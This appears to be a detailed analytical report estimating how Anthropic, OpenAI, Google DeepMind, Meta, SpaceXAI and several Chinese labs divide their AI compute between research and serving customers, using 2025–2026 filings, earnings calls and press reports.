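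Two press reports give a split of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the bill went to research and development and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of revenue at $2.4 billion. That is 27% of the $8.945 billion total, which is consistent with Downing's estimate.

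Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, which is impossible if the total for all uses was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the entire research and development expense, including salaries and stock pay. Subtracting it and the $2.4 billion cost of revenue from Anthropic's operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year leaves about $4.9 billion for sales, administration and other items, which is plausible for a company of this size.

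How much of the $2.4 billion is compute also depends on whether it includes the cloud companies' cut of sales. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and criticizes the company for not disclosing what it pays each of them. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly gave its partners about half the gross margin on such sales. If those terms still applied and the margin was 85%, the partners would have received about $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the whole cost of revenue. Anthropic therefore probably books their cut elsewhere, so most of the $2.4 billion should be compute.

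The same figures suggest that the customer share has been falling since the first half of 2025. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue has risen 135% since that period, which puts the earlier figure at about $1.0 billion. EconoTimes puts compute and infrastructure costs for the same period at $2.334 billion, so customers accounted for about 44% of them. Subtracting these amounts from the leaked annual figures leaves a cost of revenue of about $1.7 billion for the second half of 2025, or 38% of the $4.5 billion in compute and infrastructure costs. By early 2026 the share was 27%.

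That fall doesn't mean Anthropic neglected its customers, because the cost of serving them dropped from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Revenue could therefore grow fourteenfold while the total cost of serving customers little more than doubled.

### The customer share at different gross margins

A cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue implies a gross margin of 85%, which is suspiciously high. OpenAI's was 33% in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% as its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion, according to an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026), a weak secondhand source. An estimate of "over 70%" is compatible with 85% but doesn't confirm it.

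Anthropic also has an incentive to keep its reported cost of revenue low where accounting rules leave a choice, most obviously about where to book the cost of serving free users. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicted that investors would use Anthropic's disclosed gross margin as the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares.

Because the reported split may miss some customer inference, it helps to work out the share under several margins:

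customer share = (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute and infrastructure expense

The results are inferences, and Anthropic has reported none of them. They count the whole cost of revenue as compute, so they overstate the customer share if that cost includes payment fees or support staff.

| Assumed gross margin | Customer share, first half of 2026 | Customer share, third quarter of 2026 | Customer compute, third quarter |
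| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91% | 86% | $8.5 billion |
| 60% | 73% | 69% | $6.8 billion |
| 70% | 55% | 52% | $5.1 billion |
| 80% | 36% | 34% | $3.4 billion |
| 85% | 27% | 26% | $2.5 billion |

On this method, the margin cannot have been as low as the 40% of 2025, because serving customers would then have cost more in the third quarter than all of Anthropic's compute. Even a 50% margin would leave only about $1.4 billion of that quarter's compute for research, less than the company was spending per quarter in late 2025. The plausible margins are therefore 70% and up, which means customers used between a quarter and a little over half of the compute.

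The best-supported estimate of customers' share of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 is about 30%, which is consistent with both press accounts of the filing. A 55% share would require about $2.5 billion of customer inference outside the cost of revenue, about the same amount as Anthropic reported within it. Free use may account for some of that, but probably not all $2.5 billion, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

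Anthropic itself may provide a more direct answer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measurements for tracking AI development, one of which is the allocation of compute, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

### The $5.0 billion of short-term compute

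Nobody has reported a compute split for the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than its revenue. Spending grew by 78% that quarter and revenue by 47%. Between the first and second quarters, revenue had grown by 144% and compute spending by only about 64%.

Short-term contracts account for the jump. Anthropic's total compute expense rose by $4.3 billion in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on these contracts. Its other compute expense that quarter was $4.9 billion, less than the second-quarter total. Some of the second-quarter compute was probably short-term too, so long-term spending may still have grown. But Anthropic clearly needed chips faster than it was getting them through its multi-year contracts.

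The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

For the compute, the relevant cost is the premium Anthropic paid for short-term chips, since it would have paid something for the chips under any contract. At a 13% premium over comparable chips under multi-year deals, the extra cost would equal the entire loss. The premium was probably larger, since Anthropic says short-term chips cost "significantly more". A premium of about 45% would account for the whole swing from the second quarter's profit.

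Anthropic's underlying business did better than the loss suggests. Without stock pay and charitable charges, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but its operating profit in dollars rose slightly, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes online, part of roughly $895 billion in commitments.

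Customer demand probably explains the buying at short notice. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. When a company runs more coding agents, Anthropic needs chips for them immediately. The growth was also very hard to plan for. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. In the third quarter, usage grew even faster than sales because lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%.

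If serving customers had still cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in the first half, the extra usage would have required about $0.9 billion of compute. Spending rose by $4.3 billion, so either customers became much more expensive to serve or most of the additional money went to research.

Customers probably took between 26% and 61% of the third quarter's compute. Their share was about 26% if serving costs stayed at 15 cents per dollar of usage. It was 61% if the entire $4.3 billion increase went to customers, in which case the gross margin fell to about 65%.

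The contract for a rented chip doesn't show who used the chip. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign its workloads among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies. Anthropic could have used the rented chips to serve customers, or it could have moved customers onto chips that researchers had been using and rented replacements for the researchers. In both cases, Anthropic had enough money to pay a premium for more chips instead of taking them from research. A lab with less cash would have had to choose between serving customers and keeping chips for research.

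### Claude on the cloud companies' servers

Anthropic's Claude models also run on services that cloud partners operate. Epoch AI estimates that this partner-hosted inference took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, based on the $360 million that Anthropic paid those partners.

The partners reportedly received about half the gross margin on these sales. If the margin was 80%, they received 40% of the sales, which would have totaled $0.9 billion. If it was 40%, they received 20%, and the sales would have totaled $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates about $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since inference used about 40% of the company's compute, partner-hosted inference would account for roughly 10% of the total.

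This choice fits poorly with the 40% gross margin in Epoch AI's own reconstruction of 2025. At that margin, partner sales were $1.8 billion, about 40% of revenue, and partner-hosted inference took about 16% of compute. Partner sales may have been more profitable than Anthropic's average because they involve few free users, so 10% is still possible, but a range of 8% to 16% seems safer.

In 2026, more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue came through the partners. If those sales used compute in proportion to revenue, and serving all customers took 27% to 55% of Anthropic's compute, partner-hosted inference took at least 11% and perhaps 22% in the first half of the year. Anthropic may be unable to move this compute to research because it lacks operational control over the servers.

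OpenAI's even split in 2025 excludes partner-hosted inference. Excluding it for Anthropic too, at 10% of its compute, raises Anthropic's research share from 60% to 67%. The gap between the two labs' research shares was therefore wider than in their reported figures.

### How many chips Anthropic has

Anthropic's chip count is less certain than its bills. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e for the end of 2025 starts from OpenAI's figure of about 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic. As a rival, OpenAI had a reason to understate the figure, and Epoch AI gives a wide 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

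The conversion from megawatts to H100e depends on which chips used the power. Epoch AI assumes that about half of it ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, for which it uses 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e at a central estimate of 1,377 megawatts. Raising the Trainium2 share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million.

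Studies of individual sites support a total of this size. Amazon built Project Rainier, a group of data centers, for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. A Mississippi campus with about 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic as well. Together, the two campuses would give Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia and Google chips it rented.

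Anthropic's spending seems to imply a much smaller fleet. Renting Nvidia chips on three-year contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. At those prices, $6.8 billion pays for 490,000 to 600,000 H100e running all year, about half the number estimated from power. OpenAI's spending and power figures show the same conflict.

The quarterly figures in the share filing resolve most of the conflict. Only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 spending fell in the first half of the year, and spending was still rising at the end, from about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter to $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On December 31 the company was therefore spending at a rate of roughly $11.5 billion a year, enough to pay for 820,000 to 1.0 million H100e at the Nvidia prices. To afford 1.19 million, it would have to pay about $1.10 per H100e-hour, 15% to 31% less than the going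 rate for Nvidia chips. That price is plausible for a company that got about half its capacity from Amazon's cheaper chips.

Applying the 2025 split to this fleet gives about 720,000 H100e for research and 470,000 for customers. OpenAI had about 870,000 for each. Anthropic may have had about four-fifths as much research hardware as OpenAI at the end of 2025, although it spent about half as much on research compute over the year.

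The fleet has grown a great deal since. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year, more than three times its rate at the end of 2025. That would pay for about 4 million H100e at $1.10 an hour each, or 2.3 million at $2. These estimates are rough because the prices in Anthropic's short-term contracts are unknown. The actual number is probably nearer the middle of the range than either end.

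## Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI: labs inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each divide their own compute between research and customers. The parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and SpaceXAI first divide their chips among the lab, their other products and outside companies that rent computing. Each lab then divides its share between research and customers. At the end of 2025, DeepMind and MSL each probably had about half of their parent's working AI chips, while SpaceXAI had its two main data centers to itself. The split within each lab is harder to estimate. Research used perhaps half of DeepMind's share and probably well over half of SpaceXAI's. Meta discloses too little for even a rough estimate.

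### Google: dividing 3.4 million H100e

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, three-quarters of it in Google's own TPUs and the rest in Nvidia chips. To allow for installation delays, Epoch AI assumes that 69% of this compute was running, or 3.42 million H100e.

Epoch AI then splits this working fleet between Google Cloud, the business that sells computing to other companies, and everything Google runs for itself. DeepMind has a part of both, because Google sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses through Cloud:

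DeepMind's share = Cloud share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + (1 − Cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the rest

= 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

The result is a median of 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Multiplying out the central inputs gives this division of Google's fleet:

| Use | Share of working fleet | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini for businesses, through Google Cloud | 17.5% | 0.60 million |
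| Outside renters and other Cloud work | 32.5% | 1.11 million |
| DeepMind research and Gemini for consumers | 28.5% | 0.97 million |
| Google's other products | 21.5% | 0.74 million |

Only the 50% for Cloud comes from Google. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google and its parent Alphabet, put Cloud's share of the company's "ML [machine-learning] compute" at around half for 2025. It isn't clear whether she was measuring chips, power or dollars. The 35% and the 57% are guesses, with 90% intervals of about 20% to 60% and 40% to 80%, respectively.

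The 35% looks a little high. It gives Gemini on Cloud 600,000 H100e from Cloud's half, while Anthropic's spending split suggests that Anthropic's customers used only about 470,000. Epoch AI reasons that Anthropic led the market for business AI in 2025, ahead of OpenAI and then Google, and that Anthropic's customers used less than 1 million H100e. Gemini on Cloud should therefore have used less than Anthropic's customers did, though Google might have needed more chips for a smaller business if it charged lower prices. If Gemini on Cloud instead took 300,000 H100e, DeepMind's total would fall to about 1.27 million.

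The 57% may also be too high, because it leaves 740,000 H100e for Google's advertising, search ranking, translation, maps, self-driving cars and everything else outside Cloud and DeepMind. Meta has an advertising business of similar size, and its recommendation systems alone probably used more than 800,000 H100e.

Better data on the size of Google's working chip fleet would narrow the estimate of DeepMind's compute almost as much as a disclosure of how Google divides the fleet would. The estimate ranges from 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e if only DeepMind's share varies across its 90% interval, from 32% to 67%, and from 1.2 million to 2.1 million if only the size of the working fleet varies.

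Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would mean that its compute nearly quadrupled in a year. That growth rate is very uncertain because Google gave no Cloud share for 2024, and Epoch AI describes its allocation for that year as "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### How much of DeepMind's compute is research

Alphabet reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research and development. It rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, and was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The expense also includes some legal, personnel and philanthropic costs, so Epoch AI suggests that Alphabet was spending on AI research at an annual rate of perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion at the end of 2025.

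Much of that money goes to salaries and data. OpenAI spent about 42% of its 2025 research and development budget on compute, according to Epoch AI. The same fraction at Google would be $6.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. Since an H100e probably costs Google less than $8,700 a year, this would pay for at least 730,000 to 970,000 H100e.

Google's low hardware costs could raise or lower the result, because DeepMind may spend a smaller fraction of its budget on compute than OpenAI does, but each dollar buys more chips. Epoch AI concludes that the accounts "weakly" suggest on the order of 1 million H100e for research.

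SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, attributing roughly 40% of Google's total compute to DeepMind training, a category that presumably includes other research. That would be 1.37 million H100e, or 80% of Google's compute outside Cloud. The remaining 340,000 H100e would have to run the Gemini app, the AI answers in Google Search, the advertising systems and YouTube's recommendations. This is hard to believe unless Google's own figure for Cloud measures something other than chips.

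The range from the accounts, 730,000 to 970,000 H100e, equals 46% to 61% of Epoch AI's total for DeepMind, close to the research shares at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. But the top of the range doesn't fit the rest of the model. It equals all of DeepMind's compute outside Cloud in the model, which would leave no chips for the Gemini app, with its 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. A research share of about half therefore seems the safer guess.

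### Who gets Google's scarce chips in 2026

Google has had more demand for chips than it can meet. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Ashkenazi said that "just over half" of machine-learning compute would go to Cloud that year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai expected supply to stay short all year and cited strong demand from Google's own services, DeepMind and Cloud.

At a conference in March, Ashkenazi described how the company divides its compute, according to a transcript published by Alphabet (2026). Staff add up the demand from each business and from Cloud customers, then estimate what each use would yield. Cloud contracts bring near-term, fairly certain returns, while the returns from some other uses are distant. Alphabet treats its frontier models as a foundation for the whole company, which makes their return harder to compare with a Cloud contract's. Managers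 track the results frequently and can reallocate chips if demand changes. Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour a week on how Google allocates its TPUs among projects and teams.

Pichai was more explicit in an October interview, summarized in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said that DeepMind's research and frontier-model development get compute first and that Google plans for its other businesses afterward, a choice he described as "forgoing short-term revenues". He gave no figures for the compute or revenue involved.

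Under this policy, DeepMind can ask for a fixed number of chips and get all of them, while Cloud gets more than half of the total and still turns customers away. Pichai also had a reason to emphasize DeepMind's priority, since some industry observers argued in 2026 that Google was losing confidence in the lab.

Google's spending gives the claim some support. It agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. These are probably Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equal to about 280,000 H100e, which would make the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Google's own TPUs probably cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour. Google hasn't said what the rented chips are for, but EconoTimes reports that it had also leased short-term capacity to help some Cloud customers. Paying this much for extra chips makes sense if Google is unwilling to take chips from DeepMind.

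### Meta: the lab and the recommendation systems

Meta's lab, MSL, competes for compute mainly with the large AI models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Those models support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 1.72 million were running, and that MSL had 52% of the running chips. Adding about 91,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud companies brings MSL's total to about 1.0 million, with a 90% interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

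The 52% is a compromise among several weak pieces of evidence. Early in 2025, Meta forecast that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. The lab's share could still exceed half, because core business also includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. The 30% unrelated to AI all counts as core business, so recommendation systems get only 21% of the total. That is less than a third of the AI spending, and the lab could receive the rest.

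Third-party estimates are nearer to an even split. Industry commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 put recommendation systems at 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the compute Meta added that year to MSL. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 33% to 80%.

The lab gained importance during 2025. Meta hired researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "by far the greatest compute per researcher". This reveals little about the lab's total compute, since Meta could keep the promise by employing few researchers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 to train frontier models is a better indication of its earlier priorities. It made up about 15% of the company's AI compute at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about 248,000 H100e in total at the end of that year, with an interval of 124,000 to 480,000.

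Rented chips could soon supply much more of MSL's compute. In 2025, Meta signed or reportedly signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth a total of about $7 billion to $8 billion a year. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for such contracts, this would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. If all of it went to MSL, as Epoch AI assumes for 2025 rentals, the lab's compute could grow by about two-thirds without taking any chips from Meta's recommendation systems.

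All these figures combine the compute for MSL's research with the compute that serves its models to users. Meta sells little access to its models compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that research takes a high share. But free use of its AI assistant could take a great deal of compute.

### SpaceXAI: renting chips to competitors

SpaceXAI's compute is easier to count because most of it is at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has stated how many chips they hold. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and Colossus 2 had at least 278,000. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and cloud rentals, which gives the 615,000 in its September announcement. Its median estimate is higher, at 635,000, because it also includes an allowance for chips that may already have been running in the next phase of Colossus 2.

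The lab was the only user of these sites until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, about $45 billion in total. SpaceX then signed its contract with Google and another with Reflection AI, a smaller model developer that pays $150 million a month. Together the three contracts are worth about $28 billion a year.

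Anthropic is paying a high price. If it received only Colossus 1, the rent would be about $6 per H100e-hour. The rate would fall to $4.50, the same as in Google's contract, if Anthropic also received about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2. Even $4.50 is about three times the rate for three-year contracts for Nvidia chips in August 2025.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that if Grok, SpaceXAI's own model, were the company's main advantage, SpaceX would not rent a direct competitor the servers used to train it. The article also calculates that SpaceX could recover its capital spending in under a month, but it uses a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly leaves out the chips. SpaceXAI spent $6 billion on Colossus 1 in 2024 alone. That equals nearly five months of Anthropic's rent, which is still a very quick return.

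The deal suggests that SpaceX preferred $15 billion a year to the research SpaceXAI could have done with those particular chips. SpaceX may still value the lab's research as a whole. Colossus 1 consists mostly of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Morningstar describes the rented capacity as dormant. SpaceX also had an obvious use for the money, because its AI segment had free cash flow of minus $14 billion in 2025.

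SpaceXAI's own compute grew after the Anthropic deal. By mid-2026 the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 1.1 million of this remained available to the lab, over 70% more than at the end of 2025. The contracts with Google and Reflection would reduce the lab's share to about 800,000. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027, so the lab could regain the compute it gave up within months if SpaceX leases to no more large tenants.

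How quickly SpaceX could take back the chips it rents out depends on the notice terms. If it could cancel on 90 days' notice, for example, the chips would be a reserve for research. If it had to wait until May 2029, it couldn't use them in a takeoff that began before then.

SpaceX's share filing doesn't divide compute between training and inference. The nearest figures it gives are increases in "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs from 2024 to 2025. These costs rose by $1.44 billion under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue, so research and development accounted for 78% of the combined increase.

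This is weak evidence that research used 78% of SpaceXAI's compute. The figures describe one year's growth, not the total, and they appear to exclude GPU depreciation, which rose by another $1.67 billion. The AI segment also includes the social network X, whose traffic adds to the cost of revenue. If the 78% did apply to all of SpaceXAI's chips at the end of 2025, the lab would have used about 500,000 H100e for research, fewer than DeepMind or Anthropic, even though its research share would have been larger than either's.

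### What a parent company can redirect

OpenAI and Anthropic can expand research by reassigning chips that serve customers or by renting more. Google and Meta can also reassign chips from products that don't depend on their AI labs. By Epoch AI's central estimates, those products used about 740,000 H100e at Google and 830,000 at Meta at the end of 2025. Moving half of Google's to DeepMind's research would increase the lab's research compute by more than 40%, if that compute was about 850,000 H100e. Moving half of Meta's to MSL would increase MSL's total compute by about 40%.

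Google could probably make such a move quickly. Its internal work runs mostly on TPUs, and Ashkenazi called the ability to move capacity to where the company needs it "incredibly important". The move would hurt Google's advertising business. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, brought in $96.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A company could limit the damage by first pausing training of new recommendation models while still running the existing ones, though SemiAnalysis thinks scaling these models further still brings good returns.

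Google's outside customers rent a larger pool of chips, about 1.1 million H100e including other Cloud work, but much of it is committed under contract. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's revenue backlog, or sales signed but not yet delivered, had reached $567.7 billion. That equals more than four and a half years of Cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google could stop signing new customers and keep chips as contracts expire, but taking them back sooner would break its commitments.

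Some of those customers are competing labs. Anthropic rents chips from both Google and SpaceX, and SpaceX probably supplied around a tenth of Anthropic's fleet in the third quarter of 2026. If a parent company took back such chips, its own lab would have more compute for research and a rival would have less.

Alphabet could also absorb a large loss of revenue. Cloud supplied $11.1 billion of its $40.6 billion operating income in the third quarter, so Alphabet would have remained very profitable without that income. OpenAI, by comparison, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion.

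Alphabet's cash position is tighter. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending of $51.4 billion left the company with free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, and that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Alphabet expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. If Google took chips from Cloud or advertising for long, it would need to raise more from investors or build fewer data centers.

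## MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek: disclosed figures from Chinese labs

MiniMax spent 79% of its compute budget on research in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about 95% in the first half of that year, according to the companies' Hong Kong listing documents. Both shares probably fell to around three-quarters in the first half of 2026 as the companies gained paying customers. DeepSeek described in 2025 how it moves chips from serving customers to research every night.

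### The split in the listing documents

MiniMax makes chatbots, a video generator called Hailuo and a companion app called Talkie. It rents its research compute from cloud companies, and its accounts list that expense separately from the cost of serving users. In its listing document, MiniMax counts model training, experiments, large-scale evaluations and early prototypes as training, and the computing that answers users' requests as inference. These two categories roughly match the division between research compute and customer inference.

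The 2026 rows below are estimates from less detailed half-year results.

| Company and period | Research compute | Customer inference | Research share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax, 2023 | $47 million | $4 million | 92% |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $141 million | $26 million | 84% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 (estimate) | $235 million | $89 million | 73% |
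| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 (estimate) | $260 million | $93 million | 74% |

OpenAI's research share in 2025 was about half and Anthropic's about 60%. The Chinese companies' shares are probably higher because the companies are smaller. MiniMax had only $53 million of revenue in those nine months of 2025, and developing a competitive model is expensive even if few customers use it.

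Z.ai's 95% figure also leaves out most of the computing its customers did. In the first half of 2025, 85% of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own hardware. Requests to those models use none of Z.ai's compute, just as requests to OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers use none of OpenAI's.

Research compute made up about half of MiniMax's total costs, which add up to $283 million for the nine months in the company's accounts. Epoch AI gives total costs of $314 million, which would lower the share to 45%. The $31 million difference equals the company's other income, so Epoch AI seems to have added that income to the costs. Research compute was 59% of Z.ai's total costs, based on Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic's share in 2025 was 42%.

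MiniMax's accounts also help interpret those of American labs. Inference made up 93% of its cost of sales in the first nine months of 2025 and a larger share in earlier years, which supports treating most of Anthropic's cost of revenue as compute. MiniMax also seems to include free use in that cost, since its consumer products averaged 27.6 million monthly users but only 1.8 million people paid for them, and their gross margin was 5%, compared with 69% for its services to businesses and developers.

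### What changed in 2026

Neither company gave a full compute split for the first half of 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows research and development expenses of $297 million and a cost of sales of $96 million, both more than double what they were a year earlier. If compute made up the same fraction of each as in 2025, research accounted for 73% of MiniMax's compute spending. The true share could be slightly higher, because MiniMax attributes most of the increase in research and development spending to training.

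Z.ai's business changed more. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that cloud services rose from 15% of revenue to 87% in a year. The cost of providing them rose from 29 million yuan to 622 million, or about $93 million. Research and development expenses rose by only a third, to about $317 million. If compute still made up 83% of those expenses, the share implied by Epoch AI's figure for 2025, research used about $260 million of compute.

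Z.ai also reports a "compute multiplier", the cloud revenue it earns per yuan spent on computing for training and inference. The multiplier rose about 14-fold in a year while cloud revenue rose 28-fold, so total compute spending must have roughly doubled. The estimates in the table imply an increase of only about 70%. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 may therefore be too high, or Z.ai may define computing costs more broadly.

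Customers of these companies use a lot of compute for each dollar they pay. Z.ai spent about 75 cents to earn a dollar of cloud revenue in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's filing implies about 15 cents. At Z.ai's margin, rapid sales growth quickly raises the share of compute that goes to customers.

Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026), which uses Z.ai's older name, reports that both companies raised their prices for developers because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited. Higher prices limit customer demand without taking chips from research. Z.ai planned to spend most of the money from the Shanghai listing on developing models.

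### Final training runs at three companies

The listing documents don't show how much research compute went into released models. Denain and Wu estimated this by comparing a year of research spending with the cost of training the models released in the year starting one quarter later, since companies pay for a model's development months before releasing it. They counted each base model's training once, even if the company also released fine-tuned versions.

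The analysis converts each model's training operations into a dollar cost, which depends on the chips' utilization and hourly price. Nobody outside the companies knows either number, so the analysis uses a simulation with 50,000 rounds. Each round draws a utilization rate and a price, usually between $1.50 and $3 an hour, and applies both to all the models. One round might assume 20% utilization and $2.50 an hour for all of a company's pretraining. An error in either number therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction, which gives a wider range than separate draws for each model would.

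Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, about 40% of the total for MiniMax's final runs, but their 90% interval is wide, from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments for them in the total, so it understates the share for MiniMax's other models.

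Denain and Wu give research totals of $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, but the MiniMax figure is its spending in calendar 2024. The comparison is meant to cover the year to September 2025, for which MiniMax's accounts imply $180 million. The 22.6% share was probably calculated from $180 million, because removing Hailuo lowers it by 10.4 percentage points, and 10.4% of $180 million is about $19 million, close to Hailuo's estimated cost. If the share was calculated from $141 million, using $180 million instead would lower it to about 18%.

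Z.ai's $216 million for research compute is supposed to cover the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. But Epoch AI gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave only $33 million for the previous six months. The $216 million may instead be the total for 2024. It would equal 71% of the research and development expenses that Zhipu AI's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives for 2024, close to MiniMax's 74%. In that case, research compute for the intended period would be around $300 million. If the 12.3% share was calculated from $216 million, the corrected share would be about 9%.

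Final runs' share of Z.ai's research compute could be even lower, because Denain and Wu count only the fees it paid to outside computing services. They leave out equipment the company owned or leased, and in 2024 it obtained computing equipment mainly through leases. With any of these corrections, final runs still took less than a quarter of research compute at all three companies.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

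Denain and Wu use these shares to test whether labs that are catching up spend less on experiments and a larger share of their research compute on final runs. A lab at the frontier has to try many approaches to find the few that work at scale. A lab behind it can skip some of that exploration by reading the leader's papers, hearing rumors, studying the leader's models or training on their output. Even knowing that something is possible narrows the search.

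MiniMax fits this prediction, since its share is about twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. But without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is close to OpenAI's, especially given the wide interval.

Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's with or without the correction. Z.ai may also have trained its models on the output of frontier models. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, although a model could learn to do that from AI-written text on the web.

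Three companies are too few to settle the question, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. A single large release can also change a company's share from one year to the next, and OpenAI's figure covers an earlier period than the other two.

Absolute spending may be more informative than budget shares. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. MiniMax spent about $140 million over the period its figures cover, and Z.ai somewhere between $190 million and $290 million. Each follower therefore released competitive models with less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on experiments and other preparatory work. Some of the saving comes from building smaller models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that followers also need much less experimentation, even if it takes up a similar share of their budgets.

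### How DeepSeek reuses chips at night

On March 1, 2025, DeepSeek published an account of the system that serves its V3 and R1 models, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The account also appears in DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a catalog of its infrastructure software.

In a text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek says it runs inference on all nodes during the day, when demand is high. At night, when demand is low, it serves customers from fewer nodes and uses the rest for research and training. Each node is a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips.

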